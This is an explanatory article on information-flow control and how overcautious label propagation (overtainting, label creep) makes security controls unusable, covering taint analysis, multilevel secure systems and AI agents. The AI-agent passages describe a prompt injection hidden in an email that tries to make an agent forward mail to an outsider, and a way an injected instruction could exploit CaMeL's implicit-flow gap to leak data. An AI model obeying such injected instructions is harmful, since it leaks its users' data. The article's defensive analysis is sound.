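# How overcautious propagation rules make safety controls unusable and lead people to bypass them

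## Labels, propagation rules and why they err on the side of caution

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with where information goes after someone has gained access to it. It attaches a label to each piece of data, and a propagation rule determines the label of new data from the data that went into it. The usual rule is cautious and treats anything that has touched restricted or suspicious material as restricted or suspicious too. This rule misses little, but it also flags harmless data, and as the labels spread they can block so much ordinary work that people switch the control off, widen its exceptions or approve every request unread. Versions of this problem occur in program-analysis tools, military computers that hold secrets at several classification levels, alarm systems, and AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools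 such as search, email or a command line.

Access control determines which programs may open a file. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out that it does not limit what a program does with the contents once the file is open. The program can copy a salary list into a public report, by accident or by design. Labels are meant to close this gap by travelling with the data.

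### Labels and how they combine

A label is a tag that records either who may read a piece of data (its confidentiality) or how far to trust it (its integrity). Data gets its first label when it enters the system at a source, such as a mailbox, a personnel database or a web page. The system checks the label at a sink, the point where the data would have an effect, such as an outgoing message or a payment. Between the two, the data may be copied, summed or summarized any number of times. A label that only marks data as derived from a watched source, such as untrusted input, is usually called taint.

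The standard mathematics goes back to *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), which starts from a relation that specifies whether information with label A may flow into a place with label B. Denning argued that any consistent relation of this kind has three properties. Information may always flow to a place with its own label. If A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C, since otherwise a program could do in two steps what the policy forbids in one. If two labels may flow into each other, they are equivalent, and the system can drop one of them. The common notation is now A ⊑ B, which means that A may flow to B, or equivalently that B is at least as restrictive as A.

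When a program combines data, the result gets the join of the labels. The join of A and B, written A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. This keeps the result subject to the limits on its inputs without adding unnecessary restrictions. Denning justified choosing the least restrictive such label by arguing that if a program may copy two values into separate places labeled C, it should also be free to multiply the copies and store the product under C. A finite set of labels is a lattice if every pair has a join and there is a single least restrictive label.

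The simplest lattice for confidentiality has two labels, public and secret, with public ⊑ secret. Joining public with secret gives secret. For integrity, the two labels are trusted and untrusted, and untrusted is more restrictive because it limits what anyone may do with the data. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Kenneth Biba with observing that the two cases mirror each other. Confidentiality keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps it from coming from the wrong sources.

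*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) gives an example of the integrity case. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user. This one tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outsider. If the email is labelled untrusted, so is everything the model produces while that email is in its context (all the text the model processes to produce its next output), and the system can refuse to let untrusted output trigger an email to an outside address.

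A richer lattice labels each document with the set of users who may read it. A smaller set is more restrictive, and the join is the intersection. In an example from Costa and colleagues, A, B and C may read one item and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read anything derived from both. At the sink, the system compares this set with the recipients. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) require every recipient of an outgoing message to be a permitted reader of the data. For integrity, the label is the set of people who could have written to the data, and the join is the union.

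When data from two sources is combined, the intersection of their permitted readers can correctly be empty. In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov describe a user, Bob, who runs a tax program belonging to a firm of tax preparers. Only Bob may read his figures, and only the firm may read its database of methods for minimising tax. The intermediate results depend on both, so neither party may read them. Bob can read the finished form only because the firm has authorised the program to remove the firm's own restriction from it, a step called declassification.

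So the join is no more cautious than it has to be if the restrictions on both inputs should apply to the result. Labels can still end up too strict for two reasons. First, Denning's join ignores what the computation does, so the full text of a secret report and its word count get the same label, although the word count reveals very little. Second, the system has to identify which inputs to join, and it can include data that made no difference to the result.

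### Explicit and implicit flows

Drawing up that list would be easy if information moved only by copying. An explicit flow is a flow of this plain sort: a program copies a value, or computes a new value from it. An implicit flow occurs when a value decides which step the program takes. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrate it with two short statements, where x is either 0 or 1:

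```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

At the end y equals x, whichever value x had, although no statement copies x into y. Even when x is 1 and the second assignment never runs, anyone who can read y can learn x.

A monitor that watches a program as it runs and updates labels only on the steps it sees will therefore miss flows. Denning's 1976 paper includes a program, devised by J. S. Fenton, that exploits this. Let a be a secret that is either true or false:

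```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If a is true, the program skips the first conditional assignment, so c stays false and keeps its public label. The second test reads only public data, so b becomes true with a public label. If a is false, c becomes true and secret, the program skips the last assignment, and b stays false and public. Either way, b equals the secret but is labelled public.

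Half a century later, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) showed in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL, a defence for AI agents, has the same hole. CaMeL tracks labels through code written by a language model, but it raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. An injected instruction could use this to set a variable according to whether a customer's balance exceeds some threshold. The variable would still count as public, so the program could then send or withhold an email depending on its value.

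One remedy is to raise the label of the whole running process as soon as it has tested a secret, and never lower it again. Everything the process writes afterwards then counts as secret, including a great deal of data that has nothing to do with the secret. Sabelfeld and Myers note that this stops the leak in such examples but makes labels rise steadily, a problem known as label creep, which makes the system too restrictive for general use.

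### Noninterference

Judging whether a label is right or excessive requires a standard that does not depend on the tracking method. The usual standard is noninterference, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined for groups of users and the commands they may give. Informally, a system satisfies noninterference if changing the secret inputs changes nothing that people without access to those inputs can see. For integrity, the standard is that changing the untrusted inputs changes nothing labelled trusted.

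The definition involves comparing two runs of a program that differ only in the secret, to find any difference in their public output. A monitor attached to a single run covers only half of that comparison, which is why it can fail to catch Fenton's program. Analyzing the program's text before the program runs can cover both branches of every conditional. Denning and Denning proposed building such an analysis into the compiler, but they found a limit to what it could achieve.

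### Why no rule can be exact

They began with the condition one would like to enforce: a program is secure if no execution of it ever produces a forbidden flow. No procedure can decide this for every program. Consider the statement

```
if f(x) halts then y := 0
```

and suppose the policy forbids any flow from x to y. Whether a flow occurs depends on whether the computation f(x) ever finishes, and a procedure that could always settle that would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

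Denning and Denning therefore replaced the condition with one that a compiler can test: a program passes if its text specifies no forbidden flow, whether or not the program could ever execute the statement in question. The cost shows in another of their examples. The policy forbids any flow from z to y, and the program is

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

The assignment can never run, because x cannot be both equal and unequal to zero. The program is therefore harmless, but the compiler rejects it. Denning and Denning did not expect a better method to avoid such rejections altogether. They cited a proof by Anita Jones and Richard Lipton that no mechanism can reject every insecure execution of a program while allowing every secure one.

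A false negative is a harmful case that the control lets through, such as the secret that arrives under a public label in Fenton's program. A false positive is a harmless case that the control flags or blocks, such as the assignment that never runs. A word count of a secret report is harder to classify. It fails the strict test of noninterference, because a different report might have a different length, but most people would call the block a false positive if they had to wait for clearance to mention that a report runs to 4,000 words. Deciding what is harmless partly means judging how much influence is enough to matter.

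A rule can easily avoid false negatives by blocking everything, or false positives by blocking nothing. The undecidability result means that no rule can avoid both and still reach a verdict on every program. A rule that never misses a flow must therefore report some flows that do not exist. Designers of security systems mostly accept these false positives and use a conservative rule, which treats influence as present wherever they cannot rule it out.

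The theorem does not, however, establish how many false positives such a rule must produce, and people sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports. A compiler that noticed contradictory tests would pass the program above, and a further refinement would pass some other harmless program. In practice the number depends on how coarse the analysis is. Goguen and Meseguer complained that methods that chain together all potential flows leave the analyst with many cases that cannot occur.

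Language models make the analysis even coarser. A compiler can determine which variables an assignment uses, but no one can tell which parts of the context a model's reply drew on, since any passage might have affected any word. Costa and colleagues therefore label the reply with the join of the labels on everything the model received, including its tool descriptions, and concede that this may be overly conservative. Kolluri and colleagues describe the same join over all inputs as the default for generated data.

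### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise two documents and send the summary to colleagues. A, B and C may read document 1, while B, C and D may read document 2. When the agent opens document 1, the agent's context takes the label {A, B, C}. When it opens document 2, the label becomes the intersection, {B, C}. If the agent writes the summary at this point, it can send it to B and C but not to A or D, which is correct because A and D each lack permission to read one of the documents.

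Now suppose that, before writing, the agent also opens a third document from the same search, which only A and D may read. It is about something else and contributes nothing to the summary. The rule still joins its label with the others, and {B, C} ∩ {A, D} is empty, so when the agent tries to send the summary, the system blocks the message to everyone.

The user notices the problem at the final block, but the check there worked correctly on the label it received. The false positive arose one step earlier, when the rule counted document 3 among the inputs to the summary. The system could detect that the agent had opened the document, but not whether the agent had used it. The outcome is still right for A and D, but B and C are wrongly shut out, because they are allowed to read every document the summary is based on.

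Document 3 counts as "not used" only if the summary would have been the same whatever the document contained. If document 3 reported that a project was cancelled, and the agent left the project out of the summary for that reason, the document would have shaped the summary even though none of its words appeared there. This is an implicit flow, and a careful reader among B and C might infer something from the omission, so the block would be justified. A log of which files the agent opened looks the same whether or not document 3 influenced the summary, which is the argument for the conservative rule.

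### Caution and protection

Designers already give up some of the guarantee to keep their systems usable. Costa and colleagues decided against enforcing full noninterference in their agent because it would in effect forbid any tool that might write to a public place after any tool that might have read a secret. They instead enforced explicit secrecy, a weaker property that covers direct flows but not what an observer could infer from the sequence of tool calls. Myers and Liskov observe that every practical system of this kind includes some way to relax its controls, since strict control is too restrictive for writing real applications. Even with such concessions, the restrictions can make agents much less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% in task completion, the share of tasks an agent finishes correctly.

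Someone chose those concessions and wrote them down, but users also make their own. If B needs the summary by noon and the system will not release it, B can open documents 1 and 2, paste both into a personal chatbot account and have the summary in a minute. The propagation rule still has no false negatives inside the system, but it no longer applies to the data B copied out. A proof that a rule catches every flow covers only the work that people do under the rule. Each false positive gives them a reason to work outside it, so added caution can reduce the protection actually obtained.

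## Overtainting in program analysis

Developers use taint tracking to look for security flaws, such as a path by which text typed by a stranger ends up in a database command. A dynamic tracker follows taint through a program as it runs. A static tracker works from the program's text and considers every run that the text seems to allow. Either can make two errors, which *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) defines for the dynamic case. Overtainting means marking a value that does not derive from a watched source, which leads to false positives. Undertainting means missing a flow from a source to a sink, which leads to false negatives.

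### One fragment under three rules

This fragment reads a number from outside the program and then uses it in three ways:

```
1  x := input()
2  a := x + 5
3  b := table[x]
4  c := 0
5  if x = 4 then c := 1
6  d := 7
```

Suppose that the input is 4 and that everything in the table is clean. The variable x carries taint from line 1 onwards. The marks on the other variables depend on the propagation rule:

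| Variable | Data flow only | Data flow plus addresses | Data flow plus control flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | tainted | tainted | tainted |
| b | clean | tainted | clean |
| c | clean | clean | tainted |
| d | clean | clean | clean |

The data-flow rule taints a result if any value used to compute it is tainted, so it taints a. It leaves b clean because b's value comes from the table and x only selects the slot. The address rule also taints a value if the program used tainted data to find it. The control-flow rule taints a variable if a tainted test decides whether the program assigns to it. The rule's effect ends where the two branches rejoin, so d stays clean. Schwartz and colleagues note that a dynamic tracker needs some static analysis to apply this rule properly. Without that analysis, an input of 5 would leave c clean, and Fenton's program exploits this gap.

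Tracking data flow alone misses real influence here. Anyone who reads c learns whether x was 4, and b depends on x if the table's entries differ. The wider rules catch these cases but also taint values that x could not have changed. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2022) gives the example of a table with the same item in every slot. In that case b is the same for every valid x, but the address rule still taints it. Likewise, if line 5 set c to 1 on both branches, the control-flow rule would taint a constant.

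Every later computation that uses b or c inherits the mark. Schwartz and colleagues call this taint spread and say it happens because the basic method adds taint but never removes it. For instance, programs for x86 processors often set a register to zero by combining it with itself in an exclusive-or operation. The result is always zero, but the default rule taints it if the register was tainted. Some trackers detect this idiom and clear the mark. Other cases require judgement, such as cryptographic hash functions. An attacker can affect a hash function's output but cannot in practice make it produce a chosen value, so an attack detector might reasonably treat the output as clean.

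### Tainted addresses

The address rule exists because attackers can exploit table lookups. Schwartz and colleagues describe a program that reads a number, uses it as an index into a table of addresses, and jumps to the address it finds. If the program doesn't limit the index, an attacker can make it jump to the address stored in any memory cell. Data-flow tracking doesn't detect this, because the attacker chose the cell without writing to it.

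The network tool tcpdump does almost the same thing by design. It uses the first byte of each packet to pick a printing function from a table; a 4, for example, selects the function for IPv4 packets. Under the address rule, every non-trivial run of tcpdump sets off an alarm. It differs from the vulnerable program in the range of addresses the index can reach, which a taint mark does not record. A tracker could clear the mark after the program has checked that the index lies inside the table, but it would first have to recognise the check.

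Slowinska and Bos (2009), in *Pointless Tainting*, evaluated the two main uses of the address rule, usually called pointer tainting. The first is detecting keyloggers, malware that records what a user types. Operating systems typically convert key codes into characters through a table lookup, so a tracker without the address rule stops tracking the keystrokes at that step. The second is detecting attacks that overwrite ordinary data, such as a buffer overflow that raises a user's privileges. Both kinds of attack leave the program's control flow unchanged, and few other methods can detect them in unmodified programs.

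Slowinska and Bos found that pointer tainting itself creates the conditions for false positives. Most of the fixes they analysed either still produced many false positives or crippled the technique's ability to detect attacks. They concluded that pointer tainting was fundamentally unsuitable for detecting keyloggers automatically. They allowed that it might have some value against memory corruption on certain systems, though it would miss some attacks and would not work on the popular x86 architecture. A rebuttal, *Tainting is not pointless* (2010), argued that many of their objections applied only to malware analysis and not to protection against memory corruption. Slowinska and Bos (2010) answered with *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless*. The dispute was thus mainly about memory corruption, and the rebuttal left their conclusion about keyloggers largely intact.

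### Coarse marks, uncertain pointers and shortened paths

A tracker that follows only data flow can also overtaint if it tracks data too coarsely. To save memory or time, it may keep one mark for a whole array or object, so storing a tainted value in slot 3 of an array also taints slot 900. King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*, did this deliberately for library code they did not analyse. They gave each library object a single label that applied to everything going in or out, so that a secret could not lose its label by passing through the library.

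Pointers cause a similar problem in static analysis. If a pointer might refer to either of two objects, the tracker has to treat both as tainted when a tainted value is stored through it, although each run writes to only one. Das, Bose and colleagues (2022) observe that pointer and taint analyses often accept such approximations to handle large programs. Their remedy, hybrid pruning, uses information from actual runs to narrow the possibilities, but it can miss a true flow that the recorded runs never exercised.

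Static trackers also overtaint because of how they name data inside nested objects. They use access paths, such as v.f.g for field g of the object stored in field f of variable v. Objects can refer back to one another, so access paths can grow without limit. An exact analysis would have to match each read of a field with the right earlier write, and each return from a function with the right call. Doing both at once is undecidable. *Field-Sensitive Over-Tainting Reduction in IFDS Taint Analysis via CFL-Reachability* (Gui, Tao and Xue, 2026) explains that leading tools such as FlowDroid, which analyses Android apps, therefore cut every access path off after k fields. This shortcut, called k-limiting, makes the tools treat everything beyond the cut as tainted.

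Their example comes from an open-source Android app that retrieves music metadata. One of its objects has a field c, where the app stores sensitive data, and a field f, which holds an audio file. The app later logs data from f, so nothing sensitive reaches the log. But FlowDroid has to refer to the sensitive data at one point as this.a.w.c, where w is the field that holds the object. With the path limit k set to 2, it shortens the path to this.a.w, which taints the whole object, including f, and it reports a leak. With k = 3, the path keeps its final c and the false alarm disappears. A program with longer paths would still have the same problem.

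Gui and colleagues built TnFix, a tool that removes such false paths. Before the taint analysis begins, it maps which objects can sit in which fields of other objects. It can track fields exactly because it does not also try to match function calls. It then converts the map into small automata that accept only field sequences that can lead to tainted data. During the analysis, TnFix checks each access path against the automata and discards the ones they reject. In the music app, the sensitive data is reachable through c but not through f, so TnFix discards the false path.

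Gui and colleagues compared the two tools on 36 widely used Android apps, with a limit of three hours per app. TnFix completed seven apps that FlowDroid could not finish in time. On the other 29, TnFix ran 2.5 times as fast on average because it followed fewer false paths, each of which sets off further searches. It reduced false positives on those apps by an average of 12.2%, so most of FlowDroid's false positives remained.

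TnFix is meant to keep every true flow that FlowDroid would have found. Its map ignores the match between calls and returns, so it includes some paths that no run can follow, but any path it excludes should also be impossible. This holds only if the map is complete. An app's own code does not show everything that happens inside library functions, so Gui and colleagues add summaries of what those functions do.

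### False alarms from branches

Control flow has proved much harder to handle. King and colleagues measured the problem in password checks and encryption, where tracking control flow should be most worthwhile because the code routinely branches on secrets. They tested six Java security functions: three login methods from J2SSH, a library for secure remote access, and three cryptographic functions from the Bouncy Castle library. They labelled data such as passwords and keys as secret and the output channels as public. They then ran JLift, a static tool that applies the standard control-flow rule across a whole program, and examined its alarms by hand.

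JLift raised 887 alarms, of which 725 (82%) were false. All the false alarms concerned implicit flows, but so did 145 of the 162 true ones. A tool that tracked only explicit flows would have raised 17 alarms on this code, all of them correct, and missed the other 145 leaks.

Most of the false alarms involved exceptions, which are errors that can stop a Java program when, for example, it follows an empty reference or reads past the end of an array. If a program tests a secret and then crashes on only one of the two branches, the crash reveals which branch it took. After a program tests a secret, JLift therefore has to report every operation that might fail, unless it can prove that the operation is safe. Almost any line of Java can fail this way. Of the 757 alarms from exceptions that Java does not require programmers to handle, 706 were false, compared with 14 of the 46 alarms from ordinary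 branches.

One alarm in J2SSH concerned a line that creates an array after the program checks whether a username exists. A negative length would crash the program and reveal the result of the check. The length came from another array, so it could never be negative, but King and colleagues could establish this only by tracing where the program called the function. JLift flagged nearly every line in part of the code for DES, an encryption standard, and they verified by hand that none of those lines could fail.

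The 82% false-alarm rate may overstate the problem somewhat. King and colleagues counted an alarm as false unless they could confirm that the program could follow the flagged path, and JLift's check for empty references was fairly simple. The rate also varied widely with the code, from 3 of 7 alarms for password login to 199 of 209 for the hash function MD5. Many of the true alarms, however, had little practical use. Most were technical violations of noninterference, such as an encrypted output whose size depends on the size of the input.

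Programmers who write in Jif, the language that JLift extends, have to deal with such alarms before their programs will compile. King and colleagues examined Civitas, a remote voting system with more than 13,000 lines of Jif code, and found 568 empty catch statements, which make a program continue silently after an exception. The programmers had named the exception "imposs", for impossible, in 429 of these statements and "unlikely" in another 13. The empty statements satisfy the compiler, but if the programmers were wrong about any of them, the voting system would ignore a real error.

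### Why many tools ignore control flow

Dynamic trackers had the same problem. Hough and Bell cite two debugging tools whose developers tried to follow control flow. ConfAid, by Attariyan and Flinn, looks for the configuration setting that caused a failure, and with strict control-flow tracking it reported almost every setting as the cause. Penumbra, by Clause and Orso, identifies the parts of a program's input relevant to a failure. For one program, it marked almost all of roughly 15 million inputs as relevant.

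Because the cautious rule was unusable in practice, most developers left control flow out and gave up the guarantee the rule was meant to provide. Clause, Li and Orso observed in *Dytan* (2007) that most existing approaches to dynamic tainting covered only data flow. King and colleagues knew of no mainstream tool that checked implicit flows, and suggested that the human effort of sorting through false alarms could well be the reason. Hough and Bell still describe ignoring control flow as typical of software-engineering tools that use taint analysis.

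The resulting undertainting can be serious. King and colleagues give the example of a function that compares a secret number with one supplied by the caller and prints "greater" or "smaller". No data flows from the secret to the screen, so a data-flow tracker reports nothing. But a caller can use each answer to halve the range of possible values and find any 32-bit secret in 32 calls. Real cryptographic systems have leaked private keys in a similar way, by reporting which stage of decryption failed.

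This omission matters less in debugging, where a developer can work with an incomplete list of causes, and in searches for accidental leaks, where following data flow still finds many of them. But an attacker who knows that a tracker ignores branches can route a secret through one.

### Following only some branches

Several researchers have looked for ways to make a tracker follow only the branches that matter. Hough and Bell doubt that the amount of information a branch carries fully explains which ones matter. The assignment y = x % 2 reveals only whether x is odd or even, yet people expect a tracker to mark y, and marking such values does not seem to cause the same trouble as following branches. They argue that the difficulty arises because a data flow reflects what happened in a particular run, whereas a control flow also depends on the paths the program did not take. Developers of debugging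 tools want to know what caused a result, and the standard rule gives them many weak connections.

*DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) propagates taint only through branches that would otherwise cause undertainting. According to Hough and Bell, it uses symbolic execution, which works out the conditions an input must meet to send a program down a given path, and selects the paths that only one input value can reach. In the fragment above, only x = 4 leads to the assignment on line 5, so DTA++ would taint c. If the test were x > 4, many inputs would pass it, and by this criterion c would stay clean. DTA++ can therefore miss true flows, including the one in the comparison function, which leaks its secret through a series of such tests.

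DTA++ can still overtaint, because a branch it selects may taint too much of what follows. Hough and Bell illustrate this with a function that copies text and replaces each plus sign with a space. If the input is A+B, the space in the output should carry the plus sign's mark, and the B should carry only its own. But in their version, the branches do not rejoin until the function ends, so under the standard rule the plus sign marks everything the function writes after it, including the B.

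Hough and Bell's system, Conflux, limits how far a branch's influence extends. In this example, a narrower scope would cover only the instructions that write the space. This is not always enough inside loops, so Conflux also uses a heuristic to reduce the overtainting they cause. The idea is that a test is strongly connected to an assignment if that one specific condition leads to it, and weakly connected if many different conditions could.

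Hough and Bell compared Conflux with existing rules, including a leading method for reducing overtainting from control flow, on a benchmark built from popular Java programs. Conflux had the highest F1 score on 43 of 48 tests. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the tracker's marks that are correct and R is the share of true relationships that it marks. A tracker can score well while missing some true flows, and Conflux does not guarantee that it will find them all. Weighing false marks against missed flows in this way is reasonable for debugging, which was their case study, but it suits a control that guards secrets less well, because an attacker can look for the flows that the tracker misses.

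King and colleagues propose keeping the full analysis and ranking its results, with explicit flows first, then implicit flows from ordinary branches, and finally implicit flows from exceptions. The tool would still report every flow it found, but a developer who stopped reading early would miss the ones at the end.

Another approach is to measure how much information flows instead of marking data as tainted or clean. McCamant and Ernst (2008), in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, calculate an upper bound, in bits, on what a program's public outputs reveal about its secret inputs. Their method covers flows through branches and pointers, but the bounds apply only to the runs it observed. Measuring in bits makes it possible to treat the word count of a secret report differently from the report itself, since a word count below 4,096 can reveal at most 12 bits. Someone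 still has to decide how many bits are too many, and to track the total if the program answers more than one question about the same secret.

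## Label creep in multilevel secure systems

Overtainting makes developers spend time on false alarms, but in a military computer the same caution determines who may read a document. Multilevel security lets one computer hold data at several classification levels while each user reads only what that user's clearance covers. The US levels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Some files also carry codewords marking compartments, which contain material reserved for people who work with a particular operation or source. To read a file, a person needs a clearance at least as high as its level and access to every compartment marked on it. These labels form a lattice in Denning's sense, in which the join of two labels takes the higher level and the compartments of both.

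The alternative to a multilevel system was a separate machine for each level. Ross Anderson (2020), in *Multilevel security*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, relates how Paul Karger of the US Air Force had to log off from a Confidential system, walk across a yard to another hut, show a pass to an armed guard and log on to a Secret system, more than a dozen times a day. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a different problem at the Air Force's Military Airlift Command. Its flights were mostly unclassified, but on rare occasions the same aircraft and crews flew classified missions. By 1970 the command wanted to process classified data on mainframes that people without any clearance also used.

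### No reading up, no writing down

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula proposed the rules that became standard. A process (a running program) may not read data above its own level or write to anything below that level. In lattice notation, a process labelled P may read a file labelled F only if F ⊑ P, and may write to it only if P ⊑ F. A process that needs to do both must have exactly the same label as the file.

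The ban on reading up follows the practice with paper documents. The ban on writing down was new and was aimed at software. Rick Smith gives an example in *MLS Introduction* (2005), on the website Cryptosmith. An attacker hides a macro in a Confidential document and asks a Top Secret user to look at it. The macro runs with the user's permissions and tries to copy their Top Secret files into Confidential files that the attacker can read. A program with a hidden function like this is called a Trojan horse. Ordinary file permissions don't stop it, because the attacker can give the user permission to write to the attacker's files. The Bell-LaPadula rules block the copying whichever level the user works at. If the user opened the document at Top Secret, the macro can't write to the Confidential files, and if they opened it at Confidential, it can't read the Top Secret ones. Users can't switch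 the rules off, so a Trojan horse running on their behalf can't either.

Anderson traces the ban on writing data down to lower classification levels to a scare over the Pentagon's worldwide command and control system. After someone discovered that the system was vulnerable to Trojan horses, only people with a Top Secret clearance could use it. Confining such programs could let people with lower clearances back in, so the ban was partly meant to make the system more usable.

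In 1983 Fred Cohen wrote a virus in eight hours that penetrated a system previously believed to be multilevel secure. The rules let data flow to higher levels, and a virus can travel with it. Once there, the virus can send secrets back down through a covert channel, such as variations in processor speed that a low-level program can observe. Anderson reports that on ordinary operating systems, developers have consistently managed, at best, to limit such channels to about one bit per second. At that rate a one-megabyte satellite photograph would take three months to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes.

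### The high-water mark

The two rules govern movement between labels, but a system also has to choose a label for each new file. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built for an IBM mainframe in the late 1960s, already had a method. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), called it the high-water mark, after the ring left in a bathtub. From log-in onwards, the system kept a record of what each user's job had opened, and updated it with every file:

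```
level        := max(level, level of the file)
compartments := compartments ∪ compartments of the file
```

This rule applies the join one file at a time. Any file the job created took the mark's current values, and the system applied the mark again when the job closed the file, in case the mark had risen. The mark could not fall until the user logged out.

Operations staff feared that too many files would be overclassified, while security officers feared that too many would be underclassified. The rule favoured the security officers. By Weissman's own assessment, it rarely underclassified files but tended to overclassify those created late in a job.

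The 1969 paper documents how the rule worked, but the evidence on how users reacted to it is anecdotal. Marvin Schaefer, who prepared a mathematical formulation of the policy and travelled to the Pentagon almost every week in 1967–68, recalled decades later in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that users there found the rule confusing and frustrating. The worst problem was that they would create or change a file, close it, and then find it inaccessible. By his account, only people allowed to use every file opened in the session could use the new file, and that list quickly shrank to one person.

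Landwehr, in a survey of security models for the Naval Research Laboratory, wrote instead that ADEPT-50 gave its users an acceptable interface, citing conversations with Schaefer and Weissman in a footnote. Both verdicts therefore come from people who worked on the system, and neither is based on a count of inaccessible files or a survey of users. Landwehr also states that the Defense Department never certified ADEPT-50 for multilevel operation, while Schaefer states that it was approved for use in the Pentagon and part of the intelligence community. These statements could both be true if the approval was for a more limited use.

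### One working day

Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance needs to read a Secret file on troop movements and correct an unclassified memo about canteen hours. The table compares a session whose label stays fixed at Secret with one whose label floats upwards as the analyst opens files. Existing files keep their labels in both cases.

| Time | Action | Session fixed at Secret | Floating session |
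|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Log in | Session is Secret | Session is Unclassified |
| 9:10 | Correct the memo | Cannot save to the memo; a copy would be Secret | Memo saved as Unclassified |
| 10:00 | Open the Secret file | Allowed | Allowed; session rises to Secret |
| 11:00 | Correct the memo again | Cannot save to the memo; a copy would be Secret | Cannot save to the memo; a copy would be Secret |
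| 16:00 | Start a new note | Note is Secret | Note is Secret |

With fixed labels, the analyst can log out and log back in at Unclassified to correct the memo, but then cannot read the Secret file. With floating labels, the analyst can make the same correction at 9:10 but not at 11:00, although the memo has not changed. Anderson points out that programs can also lose access to a file in the middle of a transaction, and that most application software needs changes before it will run on a multilevel system.

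Under ADEPT-50, which assigned labels only to new files, the analyst could have saved the 11:00 correction to the existing memo, and the memo would have stayed Unclassified. Landwehr noted that a Trojan horse could copy the Secret file into the memo in the same way. Secrets could therefore leak through existing files, even though ADEPT-50 marked harmless new files as Secret.

The session can't safely drop back to Unclassified when the analyst closes the Secret file, because the program may still hold the contents in memory or in a temporary file. If the session did drop back, a Trojan horse could write those contents out after the file closed.

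Logging out resets the session's label but not the labels on files written during it. If the analyst saves a copy of the memo at 11:00, that copy is Secret. Opening it the next morning raises the new session to Secret, and a colleague who opens it raises their own session too. Everything people write after reading this file about canteen hours is then labelled Secret. A label raised through ordinary work can be lowered only if someone with the authority decides to lower it.

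Labels can also rise by accumulating compartments. In an example from Anderson, a process that has read files marked Secret Crypto and then reads one marked Secret Nuclear will label everything it creates Secret Crypto Nuclear. It can then no longer write to its own earlier temporary files. ADEPT-50, with four levels and up to 16 compartments, allowed 4 × 2¹⁶ = 262,144 different labels. Anderson warns that, without care, either everything ends up in the highest compartment or the system breaks up into thousands of small compartments that cannot communicate.

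### A second label for the data

Designers of compartmented mode workstations, built for intelligence analysts who combine material from many compartments, tried to separate access control from record-keeping. John Woodward of the MITRE Corporation explained the idea in a position paper in Nazario's *Security Labels for Open Systems* (1990). He objected that fixed labels forced analysts to guess a report's classification before writing it. Analysts who guessed too low couldn't read the sources they needed, while too high a guess left the report overclassified, and someone had to work out the correct label afterwards.

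The workstation therefore gave each file and process two labels. The sensitivity label controlled access and did not change in normal use. The information label started at Unclassified and rose with the sensitivity of the data. If a Secret process copied a Confidential file, the copy's sensitivity label was Secret, but its information label was Confidential. Someone with authority to downgrade the copy could use the information label as a guide.

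Oracle's *Information Label Adjudication* describes how the system combined labels. The system took the higher classification and merged the compartments with a bitwise OR, so 10100000 and 11010001 gave 11110001. It also allowed inverse words, which survived only if both labels had them. Inverse words suit markings such as permission to release data to a particular country, which should disappear when someone adds data without that permission.

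Woodward's main example is an analyst cleared for compartments A, B and C who finds nothing useful in C. The finished report's information label includes only A and B, so the analyst can propose removing C from the sensitivity label. This works if the process that wrote the report never opened a file from C. Under Woodward's rule, reading a file adds its information label to the process's label, whether or not the analyst uses anything in the file. The information label was also a high-water mark, so it could creep in the same way as the sensitivity label, although it started lower.

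Woodward listed DEC, Harris, IBM, Sun and SecureWare among the companies implementing the scheme. Sun later abandoned it. Oracle's documentation for Trusted Solaris 7 states that this and later releases do not support information labels, that the labels no longer float, and that the system treats any it receives from older machines as having the lowest level. The documentation gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the labels crept too high, cost too much or went unused.

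### Programs exempt from the rules

Some programs cannot work under the rules. A mail system keeps messages at several levels in one spool file, but the operating system gives the whole file a single label. *Fine Grained Labeling* (Picciotto and Vukelich, 1991) explains that mail, printing and database programs therefore had to become trusted programs, with privileges to bypass the system's controls and enforce their own. Picciotto and Vukelich built a prototype that labelled individual bytes so that the operating system could take over this enforcement.

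Label creep also pushed programs into the trusted part of the system. Anderson describes how a component that handles everyone's files can accumulate so many labels that no single user may access it any more. Developers then exempt it from the rules, and the trusted part grows to include much of the operating system, the windowing software and the database. Evaluators have to check all of this code line by line for the security guarantee to be meaningful, so the guarantee takes more work to check and is harder to believe.

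Microsoft avoided part of the problem by enforcing only half of a multilevel policy. Windows Vista introduced integrity levels, which creep downwards. Microsoft kept the ban on writing to higher levels but dropped the ban on reading from lower ones, so a program that opens a downloaded file keeps its own level. This prevents creep, but it also lets a program that has read a malicious file continue to change ordinary files. Anderson writes that applying the model more strictly would have required users to confirm actions even more often.

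### Everything at one level

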